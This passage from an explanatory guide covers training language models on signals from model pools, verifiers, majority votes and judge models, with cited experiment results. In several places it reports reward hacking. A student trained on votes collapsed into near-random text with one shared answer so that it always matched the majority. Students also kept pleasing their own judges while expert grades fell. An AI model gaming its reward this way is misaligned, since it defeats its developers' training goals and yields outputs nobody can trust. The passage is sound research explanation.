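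A pool is useful here because it offers more chances of a correct solution. Five models that each solve a problem 40% of the time would produce at least one correct solution 92% of the time if their failures were independent. Models fail on many of the same problems, so the real figure would be lower.

If the developer also builds preference pairs from passing and failing solutions, both solutions in a pair should come from the same model. The student then can't reduce its loss by learning to recognise one model's style.

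Most verifiers check only the final result, so they will pass a correct answer on to the student even if the reasoning doesn't support it. Multiple-choice questions are especially risky because a model can guess the letter. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to check the reasoning behind correct maths answers, and found that Llama 3.2 3B's reasoning often didn't support its answer.

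Filtering also skews the data towards problems that models in the pool can already solve. The student has the most to learn from the problems that none of them solve, and the answers to those have to come from another source.

### Spending human labels

Where no automatic check exists, human labels should go mainly to the panel's disputed verdicts, with some kept for a random sample of the unanimous ones. Disputed cases may have no special value, however, for improving the judge itself. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) compared ways of choosing examples for a judge's prompt: the answers on which the judge's repeated grades varied most, those on which it differed most from an expert, and a random selection. The random examples worked as well as the others. Each prompt held only five to ten examples, and a strong language model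 served as the expert, so the result may not apply to a judge fine-tuned on thousands of human labels.

### Majority vote in place of an answer key

For questions with checkable answers, a developer can also use the verifier during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the student answers a question several times, and each answer earns a reward $r$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

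$$A = \frac{r - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive $A$ more likely and the others less likely. Unlike a preference pair, this reward distinguishes the correct answer to 17 × 24, which is 408, from a wrong answer such as 418, no matter how well the solution is written.

Someone without an answer key can replace the verifier with a vote. The student answers each question 16 or 32 times, and its most common answer counts as correct. This pools one model's answers instead of several models', but it is the best-studied test of whether agreement can replace verification.

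Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on three sets of maths problems. At its best, the student scored about twice as high on new competition problems as before training. On two of the training sets, it matched the peak of a student trained with the real answers. On DAPO, the largest and hardest set, it reached 75% of the other student's final performance.

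This is surprising, because a vote can only return the answer the student gives most often. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, training on the vote drives the probability of that answer towards 1, whether it is right or wrong.

### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain the surprise by looking at many questions together. Each training step adds up the changes from a batch of questions and applies the total to one shared set of weights. In the batches they measured, a question's own contribution made up less than 1% of the change in the student's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore matters mainly if it changes the weights in the same direction as the other wrong votes.

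The simplest case is random error. If the verifier gives the wrong reward with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected reward is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon$$

The final $\varepsilon$ is the same for every answer, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average, leaving the correct reward multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. With 30% of rewards wrong, the expected step is still in the right direction but is 40% of its proper size. With four times as many questions, the correct signal becomes four times as large, but the random error only doubles because it grows with the square root of the number of questions.

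Errors that follow a rule don't cancel out. Wilson and colleagues compared several rewards on the same answers from Qwen3-1.7B and estimated the cosine between the average step each reward produces and the step that correct rewards produce. A cosine of 1 means the steps point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

| Reward | Wrong rewards | Cosine with correct step |
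|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct rewards, some flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct rewards, more flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Trained reward model | not applicable | 0.98 |
| Length of the answer | not applicable | −0.42 |

The first value exceeds 1 because of sampling error. In the second and third rows, the longest correct answers lost their reward and the shortest wrong ones gained it. The second row has the same error rate as the first, but the student would learn something quite different.

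This suggests that, for pooled signals, the kind of error matters more than the number. Rank labels always favour the same model's habits, and a panel may favour longer answers on every prompt, so more data won't average those errors away. Unrelated mistakes about different facts would be much less harmful.

### Where majority voting breaks down

A good update direction at each step doesn't guarantee a good trained model. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 20 steps with rewards based on either votes or correct answers, then tested both students on 500 problems from MATH. Accuracy on single answers rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with correct answers. But when each student answered 64 times and the most common answer counted, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and 84.5% with correct answers. Training with votes mostly taught the student to give its most common answer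 more consistently, while training with correct answers fixed more of the cases where that answer was wrong.

Training on votes corrected some of the student's wrong answers. Before training, its most common answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems in the test. After training, it was right on 13 of those, about three times as many as chance variation would explain.

Longer training is riskier. In the DAPO experiment by Shafayat and colleagues, the student trained on votes peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse, while the one trained with real answers kept improving. The student trained on votes had learned an easier way to earn the reward, by writing almost random text and ending with nearly the same answer to every question. Its answers then all agreed, so they always matched the majority vote.

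*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that nearly every setting tested ended in decline. Even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Part of the reason is the GRPO formula, as *JURY-RL* (2026) explains. If a share $v$ of the answers agree, each of them gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-v)/v}$, and each dissenting answer gets $-\sqrt{v/(1-v)}$. When 15 of 16 answers agree, the advantages are +0.26 and −3.87. If the one dissenting answer is correct, training pushes the model away from it more strongly than toward any of the others.

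The student's starting ability also matters. Rahman and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models on maths and science and found that voting helped only the Qwen models with extra maths training. A general Qwen model improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps. Llama did not benefit, although Wilson and colleagues' measurements of the same Llama models suggest that votes at first push them in the right direction.

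Llama 3.2 3B could learn from votes after further pre-training on 52 billion tokens of maths text and SFT on 43,500 worked solutions that included their reasoning. SFT on the same prompts without the reasoning did not work. The researchers had kept only solutions with correct final answers, so verification had already helped the model before it trained on votes.

Votes from a fixed pool of other models would avoid one of these failures. The student can't change the pool's answers, so it would get little reward for giving the same answer to every question. But the pool's shared mistakes would stay in the answer key permanently. Rahman and colleagues simulated such a key by replacing correct answers with the student's own most common wrong ones. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% of the answers corrupted, while Llama got worse once 50% were corrupted.

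### Combining votes with verification

Voting can still save work when a separate check decides the reward. *JURY-RL* uses the student's votes to choose one answer, then runs a compute-intensive proof check on only that answer to decide whether it earns the reward. If the check fails, the method uses a reward that averages zero across the group but still differs between some answers.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) makes the votes more stable without a verifier, by using rephrased versions of each question. With three Qwen models trained on MATH, the accuracy of ordinary votes dropped sharply during training, while that of Co-rewarding's votes held steady. Rephrasing may catch answers that depend on a question's wording, but a model with a misconception would usually give the same wrong answer to the rephrased question.

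For a general assistant, it is practical to sort the prompts. Those with known answers or unit tests go to the verifier, and the rest go to the panel, which passes disputed cases to people. Training on both kinds together might have prevented Llama's loss in coding. Wang and colleagues suggest adding reasoning data to their mixture but did not test it, so the right proportions are unknown.

A few hundred verified questions should stay out of training. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using such a set to decide when to stop, because the reward does not reveal a collapse. It jumped to its highest level just as their student collapsed. A control run with random rewards is also worthwhile, since earlier work cited by Wilson and colleagues found that Qwen models can improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness.

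### Questions with no verifier

No program can check whether a short story is good or whether a research plan is worth following. Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B to write stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for AI safety experiments, with a copy of each model grading its work during training. Stronger Claude models stood in for human experts and graded samples of the work.

The experts' grades rose at first and then fell within a few hundred steps, while the grades from the students' own judges kept rising. For stories, stopping at the best point achieved only 8% of the gain from training directly on the experts' grades; for plans, it achieved 39%.

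Regular feedback from the experts largely solved this. Every few hundred steps, Ye and Benton collected the experts' written assessments of the student's latest work and fine-tuned the judge on them. For stories, the method achieved about 80% of the possible gain with up to 20 times fewer expert assessments, and all of it with 3 times fewer. For plans, it achieved all of the gain with 10 times fewer. Judges trained on the experts' scores without their reasons failed sooner.

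Training directly on the experts' grades took on the order of 100,000 assessments. A twentieth of that is a large reduction, but it is still several thousand assessments, which is a lot of work for human experts. The experiment also assumes a single expert whose opinion counts as the truth.

Questions about values don't fit that assumption. Suppose a user asks whether to move a parent with dementia into a care home against the parent's wishes. A verifier could check what the law allows, and a doctor could check the claims about dementia. Neither can settle how to weigh the parent's wishes against their safety, and thoughtful people will disagree about it.

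On questions without an agreed answer, a majority label would record the minority's view as an error. If every model in the pool gives the same advice, the agreement may come more from similar training data than from a good argument. A developer can instead ask a varied group of people and keep the full spread of their answers. Another option is to write down a policy, such as setting out the main considerations without choosing for the user, and test whether the student model follows it. People still have to decide whether the policy is a good one, and they should do so openly, because otherwise the student will pick up the pool's usual approach by default.
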